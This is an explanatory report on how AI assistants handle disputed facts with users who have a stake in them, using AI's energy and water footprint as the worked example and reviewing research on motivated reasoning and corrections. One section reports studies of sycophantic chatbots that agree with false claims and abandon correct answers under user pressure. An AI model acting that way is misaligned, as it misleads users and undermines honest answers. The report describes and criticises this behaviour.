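# How AI assistants should present disputed facts to users who have a personal stake in them

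## What is a disputed fact, and what does it mean to be invested in one?

A disputed fact is a claim about the world that a sizeable part of the public rejects or doubts, whether or not experts disagree about it. Examples include claims about the safety of vaccines, the causes of climate change and the environmental impact of AI. A user is invested in such a claim when accepting or rejecting it bears on their group membership, values or way of life. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how invested people take in evidence, but how AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude should talk to them is a newer problem.

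AI's energy and water use is a convenient example because people have stakes on both sides. One user might avoid chatbots for environmental reasons and say that each prompt uses a bottle of water, while another, an engineer at an AI company, says that the footprint is trivial. The bottle figure probably comes from a 2023 estimate by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. According to Space Daily's *AI feels weightless, but it's thirsty* (2026), they estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used half a litre of water for ten to fifty medium-length replies. That is 10 to 50 millilitres a reply, so "a bottle per prompt" overstates the estimate by a factor of at least ten. Fadilpasic (2026), in *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water*, still writes of "an incredible amount of water" going to cool servers. People on the engineer's side have favourite comparisons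 too, and Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* fact-checks one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made about almonds.

### Four kinds of dispute

What the assistant should say depends on what sort of disagreement it has in front of it.

The public is divided on some questions even though the evidence is clear. Human-caused climate change is the standard example. *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, by Yale law professor Dan Kahan, gives 2014 survey figures showing that about 75% of Americans on the left half of his political scale said human activity was the main cause of global warming, compared with 22% on the right half. An assistant should answer this kind of question by stating the conclusion plainly and giving the evidence for it. Giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one would be false balance.

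On other questions, experts disagree. Labour economists, for example, have argued for decades about how many jobs, if any, are lost when the minimum wage rises. In these cases, an assistant should give the range of expert opinion rather than one flat, confident answer. It should also explain why the experts disagree and mention it if most of them lean one way.

In some disputes, both sides can be right because they count different things. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*, a UN report put the water use of a text prompt at about 29 millilitres, far above the figures AI companies publish for their own systems. At least part of such a gap can come from the system boundary, which is what an estimate counts. One estimate may count only water that evaporates at the data centre, while another may add the water that power stations use and a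 share of the water used to train the model. An assistant that calls one of the figures false has misunderstood the dispute. It should say what each figure includes and which one bears on the user's question.

Finally, people sometimes express a disagreement about values as one about facts. In a summary posted on the blog Marginal Revolution (*The moralization of artificial intelligence*, 2026), de Mello and colleagues report that, in representative samples of Americans, a majority of those who opposed AI said their view would not change even if it proved safe and beneficial. The researchers call this consequence insensitivity and take it as a sign of moral conviction. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most participants did not oppose AI, so the finding describes a minority. *Taking no seriously*, a survey by the AI company Inflection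 AI, points in a similar direction. Environmental impact was the reason for not using AI that people ticked most often, at 62%, yet barely 7% had brought it up unprompted. People who tick a reason on a list but seldom volunteer it may be using it to justify their choice afterwards, or they may believe it and not have thought to mention it.

De Mello and colleagues go further and suggest that a person who offers one weak practical objection after another is feeling rather than thinking. That seems too strong. Someone who objects that companies trained AI on artists' work without permission is giving a reason, and no evidence of benefit can refute it. In such disputes, the assistant should get the facts right and then say that they do not settle the matter. It can correct a number, but it should not imply that the corrected number obliges the abstainer to start using chatbots.

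Real remarks mix these kinds. "Each prompt uses a bottle of water" misquotes an estimate and depends on where the system boundary is drawn, and it may also express an objection to the industry as a whole. The engineer's "trivial" likewise depends on what the comparison is and whether it refers to one prompt or all of them. An assistant that only corrects the abstainer's arithmetic may have answered a question she did not much care about.

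### How a belief comes to mark a group

An invested user may well be right. What sets her apart is that the answer has consequences for her beyond the question itself.

Kahan's clearest demonstration of this concerns evolution. Surveys of American science knowledge include a true-or-false item stating that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with an average score on Kahan's 18-item test of science comprehension, a relatively nonreligious person had about an 80% chance of answering "true", and a relatively religious person about 30%. On other items, such as which gas is most common in the atmosphere, religious and nonreligious people with the same overall score did equally well. The gap disappeared when the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution". The religious respondents knew what the theory says, but with the original wording they could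 not show it without also professing a belief at odds with who they are.

Climate change is a similar case. In Kahan's sample, the correlation between people's political outlook and how much risk they saw in global warming was 0.65 in magnitude, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two measures of politics, party allegiance and left-right ideology, correlated at 0.64. You could therefore infer about as much about someone's politics from their opinion on climate risk as from their answer to a direct question about politics.

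Why would anyone hold a factual belief on these terms? Kahan's answer is that it can be the sensible thing to do. One shopper's or voter's opinion has no effect on the climate, so a mistake costs her nothing. Falling out of step with the people around her can cost her a great deal. *Trust Me, I’m a Scientist* applies the term "socially adaptive beliefs" to views that people adopt to show loyalty and avoid punishment, especially where error is cheap. Van Bavel and Pereira, in *The Partisan Brain*, build a general model of political belief on the same idea, and CREST's *The Partisan Brain* sets out what a political party gives its members: a sense of belonging, status, guidance on values. The wish to be accurate has to compete with all of that. (Other researchers blame the climate divide on quick, intuitive thinking. Kahan replies that the divide is widest among the people who reason best.)

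There is direct evidence that groups penalise members who break with them. *Tribalism and tribulations* (2023) followed 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. Group members who did not share the fake news that others in their group were sharing got less interaction from them over time, and the penalty was larger than for not sharing other content. Because the study measured what people posted rather than what they believed, it shows a penalty for not joining in, not for a change of mind. *Redefining Loyalty* reviews research on dissenters more broadly and reports that groups often criticise or marginalise them, particularly when the group feels insecure about its standing.

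The audience also matters. In three studies with 4,680 participants, *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* found that people favoured their own side's news more when they believed their own side was reading. A conversation with an assistant usually has no such audience, which may make it easier for the user to concede a point, though her friends may still object afterwards.

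For the abstainer, giving up the bottle-of-water figure could mean admitting that she has turned down a useful tool, and perhaps lectured other people about it, because of a bad number. The engineer would have to wonder whether his work does the harm its critics allege, and his salary gives him another reason to avoid that question.

On present evidence, AI's environmental footprint is less of a badge of this sort than climate change. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) reports a survey of 8,512 adults in which 39% called data centres mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good. The share saying mostly bad was 50% among Democrats and 31% among Republicans, a gap of 19 points, though it reached 66% among liberal Democrats. Kahan's climate gap was 53 points, although the questions differ too much for a strict comparison. A 2025 poll, EPIC's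 *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, found a smaller party gap than Pew did, with 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expecting AI to do the environment more harm than good.

Social pressure also seems modest, at least by people's own account. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans who do not use chatbots for their reasons, 14% said others would judge them for using one, and only 3% called this a major reason. In TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, 11% of respondents named environmental and energy concerns as a barrier to using AI. So an assistant should not assume that everyone who asks about water is invested, since many of them are probably just curious.

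### Two ways to fail

An assistant can go wrong with an invested user in two ways. The first is sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to want even when that makes it less accurate. A sycophantic assistant tells the abstainer that AI is draining the rivers and the engineer that the worry is overblown. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists the forms that researchers have measured, including agreeing with false statements, supporting the user's existing politics and failing to question how the user frames a situation.

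The other failure is perceived partisanship, the user's belief that the assistant favours one political side, whether or not it does. If the assistant tells the abstainer that her figure is too high, she may think it is defending its maker's product, and she has some reason to be suspicious, since the maker profits when she uses it. If it tells the engineer that the total footprint is large enough to matter, he may think it is taking an activist's side.

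An assistant's accuracy under pressure tends to trade off against users' approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model: one told to put accuracy first while staying respectful, one told to be gently supportive, one told to agree with the user almost regardless, and one given no extra instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed contested policies with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect than the most agreeable one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5) and trusted it less than the uninstructed one (3.73 against 4.26).

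Softening the chatbot's manner did not solve the problem. The gently supportive version was allowed to point out mistakes, but its accuracy under pressure fell to 44.7%, and users did not rate it detectably higher than the uninstructed version. These findings are limited because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks and could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. If they disliked the way it was expressed, there is room to improve how chatbots disagree.

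Users are also poor judges of which failure they are looking at. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, even though those chatbots gave a one-sided selection of facts, and saw chatbots that challenged their beliefs as highly biased. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants who talked to a sycophantic AI described it in written comments as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, a difference well within chance. A developer who tuned an assistant until nobody complained of bias could easily make it sycophantic.

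### Reading a belief-change experiment

Researchers mostly use one design to test whether a message changes minds. Participants first rate how far they accept a claim, or how sure they are of it, on a numbered scale. The researchers randomly assign them to groups, so that the groups differ only by chance, then give one group the message and a control group something else or nothing. Everyone rates the claim again, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average changes. The control group is essential because ratings also change for other reasons. In Naveed and Fain's study, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between the four versions, so a researcher who tested only one version would have credited it with the whole rise. Researchers report effects in scale points or in standard deviations, which measure how widely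 ratings spread and allow comparison between studies with different scales. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a five-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 58th percentile.

The direction of the scale also matters. Compared with the uninstructed chatbot, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the policy statement under discussion. For a participant who already disagreed with the statement, a shift in that direction means holding the same opinion more firmly rather than changing their mind.

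## What is known about how much energy and water an AI query uses?

Answering a short chatbot question with a few paragraphs of text takes roughly 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for just under two minutes. Companies and outside researchers have largely agreed on this figure since 2025, and it is the best-supported number in the dispute. Some uses of AI take hundreds of times as much energy, though, and estimates of water use vary more than estimates of energy use. It is still unclear whether data centres push up household electricity bills.

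### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 Wh, based on analysts' early assumptions. According to Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, his figure ignored batching, in which one server handles many users' requests at once. Batching spreads the server's power over those requests, so an estimate that ignores it overstates the energy each one uses.

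The next figures came from the companies. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water (a third of a millilitre). He did not explain how the figures were calculated. WIRED (2025) pointed out that he also did not define an "average" query or say whether the figures included training the model.

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its assistant, Gemini, used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, based on measurements from its own data centres. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database of 134 published energy estimates, records a second Google figure of 0.10 Wh for the same prompts, which covers only the chips that run the model. The larger figure also includes the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling. These additions explain most of the difference,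 but the smaller figure also draws on Google's busiest machines and most efficient sites.

In a 2026 paper in *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues estimated the energy per query from the power draw of a server. They divided that power by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the server can produce each second for all its users combined, then multiplied by the length of an answer and by an allowance for cooling and other overheads. They ran this calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values. For large models and a typical answer of 300 tokens, the median was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

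All of them work for Microsoft, which has the same interest in a low number as Google and OpenAI. But outsiders have reached similar estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh in 2025 and thought this more likely too high than too low, while a team led by Nidhal Jegham inferred 0.42 Wh from how fast OpenAI's GPT-4o answered. Bahi finds that five estimates for mainstream chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. All 33 estimates for a short answer in the database span a factor of 100, with a small open model the lowest and de Vries's 2023 figure the highest.

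Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher, at about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It comes from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide the group updated in July. Unlike the earlier estimates, it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### The bottle of water

The "bottle per prompt" figure has a more direct source than the 2023 study of GPT-3, which estimated one bottle for every ten to fifty replies. In September 2024, the Washington Post worked with Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote that study, on a new estimate for GPT-4. Fortune reported the result as 519 millilitres for a single 100-word email. Someone who says "a bottle per prompt" may therefore be accurately repeating this bad estimate rather than misquoting the better one from 2023.

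Ren's method multiplies the energy a reply takes by the water consumed per unit of energy:

water per reply = energy per reply × (cooling water per kWh + power-station water per kWh)

For GPT-3, the study assumed that each reply used about 4 Wh. At an average American data centre, that meant 2.2 millilitres of cooling water on site. Power stations consumed about another 13 millilitres per reply, at 3.142 litres per kilowatt-hour. Roughly half of the power-station water evaporated from lakes and rivers behind dams, and many of those dams would exist without AI.

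For GPT-4, Ren seems to have used the same formula with 140 Wh instead of 4 Wh. He did not publish his working, but Andy Masley tries to reconstruct it in *I might have found the specific way*, using a podcast interview and a later paper. Masley is an independent writer who thinks people worry too much about chatbots' water use. An industry group has promoted his work, and he denies taking its money. He suggests that Ren started from a smaller open model, Llama-3-70B, which would need about 5 Wh to write a 150-word email. GPT-4 was rumoured to be 26 times as large, which would bring the figure to about 130 Wh.

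Masley finds several errors in this estimate. GPT-4 reportedly used only a fraction of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each token, which would make the scaling factor about six times too large. The figure for the smaller model came from a research set-up that was probably 4 to 20 times less efficient than a commercial one. Two smaller errors about the length of the text each inflate the estimate by a further factor of 1.5. Correcting all of these would reduce the estimate from 140 Wh to between 0.5 and 2.6 Wh.

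The reconstruction is plausible but partly guesswork, since OpenAI never confirmed GPT-4's design and the errors may overlap. A simpler check doesn't depend on the reconstruction. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so 140 Wh would mean one email occupied a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice, such a server handled many requests at once and finished each in a few seconds.

Ren has since withdrawn the figure as a description of today's chatbots. He told Nautilus that it was outdated because models had become more efficient, and he told Sentient Media that it was the best estimate possible at the time. He now estimates that an average chatbot reply uses about 15 millilitres, or roughly a thirtieth of a bottle, including water used at power stations. Efficiency gains can hardly explain the whole change. A year before the Post's article, De Vries had already published his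 figure of 3 Wh, and critics consider even that too high.

Even the revised figure is nearly 60 times Google's 0.26 millilitres. Google counted only water used at its data centres, and both Ren and de Vries-Gao (formerly de Vries) objected when the figure was published. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, quotes de Vries-Gao's complaint that Google was "not telling the complete story". They were right about the omission, but it explains only a small part of the gap. Generating 0.24 Wh consumes about 0.75 millilitres of water at the American average, which would raise Google's figure to about one millilitre. Reaching 15 millilitres requires a different assumption about energy, of around 4 Wh a reply. By the same arithmetic, the UN report's 29 millilitres would imply about 8 Wh, unless the report assumed a more water-intensive power supply. An assistant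 would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole disagreement to whether the water used to generate electricity is counted.

Researchers disagree about whether to count the water used by power stations. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has studied data centres' water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks it should not count, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries. Two Harvard researchers include it but treat it as a separate problem, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Separating it from cooling water seems the most useful approach for someone asking about a particular place, since cooling water comes from the supply near the data centre and the power station may be far away.

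*Put Down that Latte* (Sinclair, 2026) reports a newer estimate, from November 2026, by the consulting firm Enverus. It found that spending $25 a month on leading AI models corresponds to about 1.9 gallons (7 litres) of water, including the water used by power stations. The same spending on household electricity from a gas-powered grid corresponds to 31 gallons. Enverus sells services to energy companies and data centres, and measuring water use per dollar makes expensive products look less water-intensive.

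### Longer answers, reasoning and agents

The 0.3 Wh figure describes a short text answer, but people increasingly use AI for other things. A model generates its output one token at a time, so energy use rises roughly in line with the output's length. Reasoning models use more energy because they write out long workings before they reply. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the typical output from 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy per query rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Larger models also use more energy, and size is the main reason why one open model needs only about 0.03 Wh to answer while another needs 1.9 Wh.

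The table below lists Bahi's central estimates by task. The last column compares them with the average American household's daily electricity use, which Ostrovsky puts at about 29,000 Wh.

| Task | Estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Share of a household's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.001% |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 0.004% |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 0.01% |
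| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 0.02% |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 0.4% |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 0.5% |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 7% |

The lower rows are much less certain than the first. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study, and those for agents come from two people's records of their own use. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, and it uses so much energy because it rereads its growing record of the work at each step. Providers store that record to reduce the energy needed to reread it, but none discloses by how much. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, whose logs produced the 150 Wh, tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read new text, which accounts for most of the range. The two analysts' estimates for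 a whole coding session were 41 and 600 Wh.

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* explains that Hausfather looked into this because the reassuring figures for single queries seemed to him hard to square with forecasts of enormous total demand. Fast Company Middle East misprinted his result as 150 kilowatt-hours instead of 150 watt-hours. The misprinted figure is a thousand times too high and would run an American household for five days.

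"Typical" figures can also mislead, because a median describes the middle query and a few very long queries pull the average well above it. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, a billion ordinary queries take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice their median. (Part of the difference is an allowance for networking and spare capacity.) Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled this for Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts users typed understated the total 3.4-fold at present, and about 15-fold in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. They also give the error as a factor of two to six, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. The corrected total is still modest, at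 17.3 megawatt-hours a year for a university of 20,000 students, or less than 1,000 Wh per student.

### One person's share

Someone who only chats with an AI and sends 50 messages a day uses 30 Wh, at Epoch AI's figure of 0.6 Wh per message. That is about 0.1% of the household's 29,000 Wh. They would have to send more than 480 messages a day to reach 1%. In the interview *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley gives a similar range of 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise one person's emissions and water use by 1%.

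The abstainer therefore saves very little electricity by avoiding a chatbot. But if the engineer runs coding agents all day, the 2,150 Wh they use is as much as about 3,600 of those messages, so "trivial" is a fair description of his chat use but not of his whole working day.

### From one query to the grid

Text chat accounts for a small share of the energy AI uses, even at billions of queries a day. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. At an average of 0.73 Wh each, they would have drawn about 76 megawatts around the clock. Ostrovsky estimates that all AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, more than a hundred times as much. The rest goes to training, experiments, agents, video and other uses, but there is no public breakdown.

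The size of AI's current footprint is still disputed, but there is agreement that it is growing. In the United States, AI uses a few percent of the country's electricity, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%), and data centres' power needs are roughly doubling every year. Citing a 2024 government report, Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that American data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of national electricity in 2028. The International Energy Agency attributed less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions to data centres in 2025, and AI was responsible for only part of that. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) gives the highest recent estimate, 1.2% of all greenhouse gas emissions, which it describes as more than five times what others have reported.

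Water use looks less alarming at the national level. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that data centres consumed about 0.2% of America's fresh water in 2023. Nautilus reports that Cornell researchers expect American data centres to consume between 731 and 1,125 billion litres a year by 2030.

### Local effects

National percentages are of little use to someone who lives next to a data centre. The clearest documented harm is in Memphis, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data centre. In an analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Many other data centres are far from homes or run on grid power, so Memphis is a poor guide to the average site.

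Water use and its effects also depend on location. In 2024, the Google data centre that used the most water, in Iowa, averaged about 2.7 million gallons a day, though most of the company's sites used far less. Fengqi You, the Cornell engineer behind the 2030 forecast, told WIRED that water was not a nationwide crisis in the near term but that new data centres would be "a big problem" where it was already scarce. Evaporating water is a power-efficient way to cool a building, as Wierman and Ren (2026) note, so a site that saves water usually needs more electricity, often from local power lines that are already under strain.

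The best-known error in this debate comes from the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote in her book *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population. Masley noticed that she had mixed up units, which made the figure about 1,000 times too high. In late 2025 Hao publicly acknowledged the mistake, thanked him and said she would work with her publisher to fix it. Her concern about the site was still reasonable, because even by the corrected figure, a single building might have used as much water as the whole town, in a country nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought. Google dropped the project after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

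The effect of data centres on electricity prices is the least settled question. A new data centre can raise bills if the utility has to build power lines and plants for it and spreads the cost over all customers. It can also lower bills if the utility has spare capacity, because the utility's fixed costs are then spread over more sales. Ostrovsky describes evidence for both effects. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025.

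More recent figures suggest that data centres have raised electricity prices. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices across a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise, or 19 percentage points, to the building of data centres. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts. Wholesale prices are also only part of a household bill. Researchers have not established whether AI has raised household bills, so an assistant would overstate the evidence if it told a worried homeowner that AI had raised hers or that it had not.

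### What companies do not disclose

Much of this uncertainty exists because companies keep their data private. Bahi found per-query disclosures from only three companies: Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Mistral's disclosure covers water and emissions but not energy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is not one of the three. No provider has published measurements for its agents, for which the figures are largest and least certain.

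Data about individual sites are also hard to get. Companies often have their partners sign nondisclosure agreements about new projects. *AI is thirsty* (Kapanadze, 2026) cites European investigative journalists who found that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had persuaded the European Commission to keep data centres' water use secret. In Oregon, a city fought the state's main newspaper in court for months in 2022 to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. After the lawsuit, Google began to publish its data centres' water use every year.

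## Does a stake in the answer stop people from accepting evidence?

A stake in the answer usually doesn't stop people from accepting evidence. In large experiments over the past decade, people who saw evidence against a belief their side favours mostly moved some way towards the evidence, and opposed groups moved by similar amounts. Until about 2016, the prevailing view was much more pessimistic. A stake does seem to make people somewhat worse at interpreting unwelcome evidence and harsher in judging it. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by its strength.

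### The case for motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the theory in a 1990 review. *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2017) summarises it as saying that people want to reach accurate conclusions, but also conclusions that suit what they already believe. Kunda called the second kind of motive "directional". She thought people needed respectable-looking reasons to believe something, so a directional motive works by steering which memories they search and how hard they look for flaws. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) compares this to a lawyer starting with the client's case and assembling the evidence for it.

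In a classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding that they did not. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better done. After reading about both, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become less so. But the students themselves reported how far their views had shifted, and people may be poor judges of that.

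In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported similar results for gun control and affirmative action. They told students to be even-handed, but the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to think of objections. The bias was clearest in those who knew most about politics.

The most striking evidence that ability makes the problem worse came from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They showed 1,111 American adults one of four versions of a table. In one version, the numbers came from an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes. (The last column is added here, and participants had to work it out for themselves.)

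| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People did better without the cream, but a reader who looks only at the biggest number, 223, could easily conclude that it works. A second version swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. The other two versions used the same numbers for cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling instead of rashes getting worse or better.

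Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, and 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy (skill with numbers) got it right. On the gun question, only 57% of the top tenth did, and the errors followed party lines. People who would welcome the correct answer were more likely to find it than those who would not, by 45 percentage points among highly numerate people and 25 points among less numerate people.

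Kahan and colleagues attribute this to how much effort people make. If a quick glance at the table gives a pleasing answer, people stop there. If it gives an unwelcome one, they look again, and numerate people are then better able to find the correct reading. So numeracy helps mainly when the truth is welcome. If that is right, the engineer, who reads data for a living, could be harder to correct than someone who struggles with percentages. But the estimate was imprecise even in the original study, where the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

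### Numerate people are not more biased

The numeracy result has not replicated well. Before Stagnaro and colleagues ran their own test, one independent team had reproduced it in Australia, six had failed to, and three had found mixed results. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reported one of the failures. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters also argued that small samples that did not represent the American public might explain the failures.

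Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer that objection. They used a panel that samples the American population at random, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Their 2,355 participants, about twice as many as in the original, each read a table with Kahan's numbers on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. More numerate people answered more accurately, and it made practically no difference whether the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, and the more numerate half only 2 points. This tended towards the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

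That is good evidence against the idea that clever people are the most biased, but politics still made a difference. Across all five topics, participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. Ballarini and Sloman also found motivated reasoning in general, but not the numeracy effect. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found motivated reasoning too, though its result on numeracy was inconclusive. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found neither effect. Its 1,114 participants read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every one. So the bias is real but modest, and it appears on only some disputed topics.

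### Corrections rarely backfire

A more alarming idea is the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more strongly than before. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made it famous. In the paper's best-known experiment, 130 students read a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some read a version that added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

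The correction worked on very liberal students and had no detectable effect on moderate liberals and centrists. Students to the right of centre who read it agreed more with the false claim than similar students who did not. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who mentally argue hard against a correction may end up with more reasons for their old view. But only a quarter of the students were right of centre, so that last result came from about 33 people, some of whom never saw the correction.

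Wood and Porter (2016) then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they tested corrections of misleading claims by politicians from both parties on 52 issues, and none of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant shift towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Participants' politics still mattered a little. The researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, and that they themselves did not want to discard decades of research on motivated reasoning.

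Nyhan now holds much the same view. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he points out that even the original research found backfire in only two of five studies, and he calls such effects "extremely rare in practice". In a later study, he, Reifler, Wood and Porter corrected a claim by Donald Trump about crime, and the correction reduced false beliefs whichever presidential candidate participants supported.

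According to Nyhan, false beliefs last because corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and partisan media keep repeating the claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had returned to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. An assistant has an advantage because it can answer as soon as someone raises the claim. But if the abstainer's friends repeat the bottle-of-water figure every week, the effect of one good answer may not last.

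People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion. Nyhan describes studies in which partisans updated their factual beliefs but assigned blame in a way that suited their side, or decided the source was not credible. The abstainer might similarly accept that a chatbot reply uses far less than a bottle of water and still think the industry is growing too fast, which isn't necessarily a bias.

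### Opposed groups move in the same direction

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that persuasive information generally moves people on both sides of an issue in the same direction and by about the same amount. One of his examples is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby, using a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax. This was a fairly hard test of the claim because the article was partisan and offered little evidence.

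Among about 1,000 people recruited online, Democrats and Republicans who had not read the article differed by just over a point on a seven-point scale of support for a flat tax. Among policy professionals in Washington, they differed by about 2.5 points. In both samples, the article moved Democrats and Republicans towards the flat tax by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point, even though the professionals were probably more invested in tax policy than the online sample.

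Most effects in Coppock's experiments are smaller, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains. He found no backlash in any experiment, including a replication of the death-penalty study. But if both groups move five points in the same direction, the gap between them stays the same.

Coppock also thinks researchers have often mistaken dislike of evidence for rejection of it. In his example, an uncle argues for stronger border security at Thanksgiving dinner. His progressive relative might like him far less afterwards and yet support slightly more spending on the border. Similarly, a user who calls an assistant's answer biased may still have shifted their view slightly towards it.

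### Disagreement without a motive

Two people who care only about the truth can appear to be engaged in motivated reasoning. If they start with different beliefs or trust different sources, they can see the same evidence and still disagree, each finding fault with whatever contradicts them.

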